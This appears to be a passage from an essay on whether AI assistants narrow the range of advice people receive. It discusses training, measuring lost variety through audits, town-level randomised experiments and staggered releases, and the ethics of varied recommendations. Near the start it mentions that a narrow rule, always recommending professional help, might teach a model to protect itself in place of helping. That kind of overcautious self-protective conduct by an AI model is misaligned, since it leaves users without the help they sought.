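Anthropic generally prefers to train judgment rather than strict rules, partly because it finds that training a narrow behaviour can change a model more broadly. Its example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional, which might teach a model to protect itself instead of helping. A rule to list four policies in every political answer might similarly teach evasiveness. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude may not always behave as the document intends, so its actual behaviour still needs to be checked.

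### Would several varied assistants be enough?

A company can make its assistant's answers more varied without making them differ more from its competitors' answers. Suppose three assistants each recommend the four inequality policies in proportions that match the survey's. Each assistant's users receive a range of views, but the range is the same for all three. If all three leave out a fifth policy, such as stronger trade unions, people won't find it by switching assistants.

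Conversely, if four assistants each recommended a different policy to everybody, no single assistant's advice would vary, but their users as a group would encounter all four policies. The variety of advice the public received would then depend on how many people used each assistant.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows that using models from more companies may add little variety. One of their ordinary sets of candidate responses came from 21 models by different developers, and it was much less useful for training than the set from a single model prompted to write different responses. The 21 models had similar default values.

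Better training methods could even increase this similarity. If every company matched its assistant to the same survey, all the assistants would share the survey's mistakes. A company that wanted to widen the range of advice available to the public would need to know what its competitors' assistants recommend, and its own preference data doesn't contain that information.

### Measurement after release

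Outsiders can detect a loss of variety by sending the same questions to every assistant each month, but they would need to repeat each question many times. Suppose an update reduces the share of answers recommending lower taxes from 10 to 5 percent. With 100 answers before and 100 after, the difference has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the drop could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 answers each time, the standard error is about 1.2 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the drop.

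Audits of this kind can also track how often different companies' assistants agree. They should cover the products people use as well as the underlying models, since a company can introduce a slant by changing one line of an assistant's instructions, as happened with X's instructions to Grok. But audits measure answers, which readers may ignore. Artificial questions also lack the personal details and earlier messages that could make real answers more varied.

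Reviewing real conversations measures the effect on people more directly. Anthropic has announced a large-scale analysis of disempowerment, which it defines as interactions that leave people less able to form accurate beliefs, make authentic value judgments or act on their own values. Such an analysis can find conversations in which an assistant seriously distorts someone's thinking, but a half-point shift in belief would probably be undetectable in any one conversation.

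A developer could measure such a shift by randomly assigning each of several towns one of two versions of an assistant, then surveying residents, including those who don't use it.

When an experiment assigns whole towns to groups, surveying 500 people in one town gives less information than surveying 500 people from all over the country, because people in the same town resemble one another. Suppose there are 100 towns in each group, opinions on a scale of 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 10, and 1 percent of the variance is between towns. With 500 people surveyed in each town, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 0.43 points between the groups. Surveying everyone in much larger towns would improve this only to 0.40, so adding more towns would help more.

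That is enough to detect a half-point shift if it affects all residents. If only a third of them use the assistant and nobody else is affected, the town's average moves by 0.17 points and the experiment will probably miss it. Asking the same people before and after would help by removing much of the lasting difference between towns and individuals. People can also talk to friends in other towns or use a competitor's assistant, which would hide part of the effect by making the groups more alike.

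A company could also measure these effects by releasing a new version to different regions in random order over several weeks. Qiu and colleagues used release dates to study conversations with GPT models, but everyone got each new version at the same time. With a staggered release, the regions still waiting would show how news and the season affected opinion without the new version. The release would have to last long enough for beliefs to change, and a company may not want to hold back a better product for months.

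### How much variety is enough?

The developer sets the value of α, decides which responses count as good, and chooses how many answers to score together or which population to match. Experiments can show the consequences of these choices, but people who agree on the consequences can still disagree about which choices to make.

Suppose 1,000 patients ask which of two treatments to try, and the available evidence suggests that treatment A is better than treatment B by one point per patient. Recommending B to 100 of them means an expected loss of 100 points, but it may reveal that B is better, which would benefit everyone who asks later. A developer could calculate whether the expected gain is greater than the loss by estimating how many people will ask and how likely B is to be better. The calculation wouldn't settle whether it is acceptable to give 100 people advice that looks slightly worse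 for them so that others can benefit, or whether they should be told.
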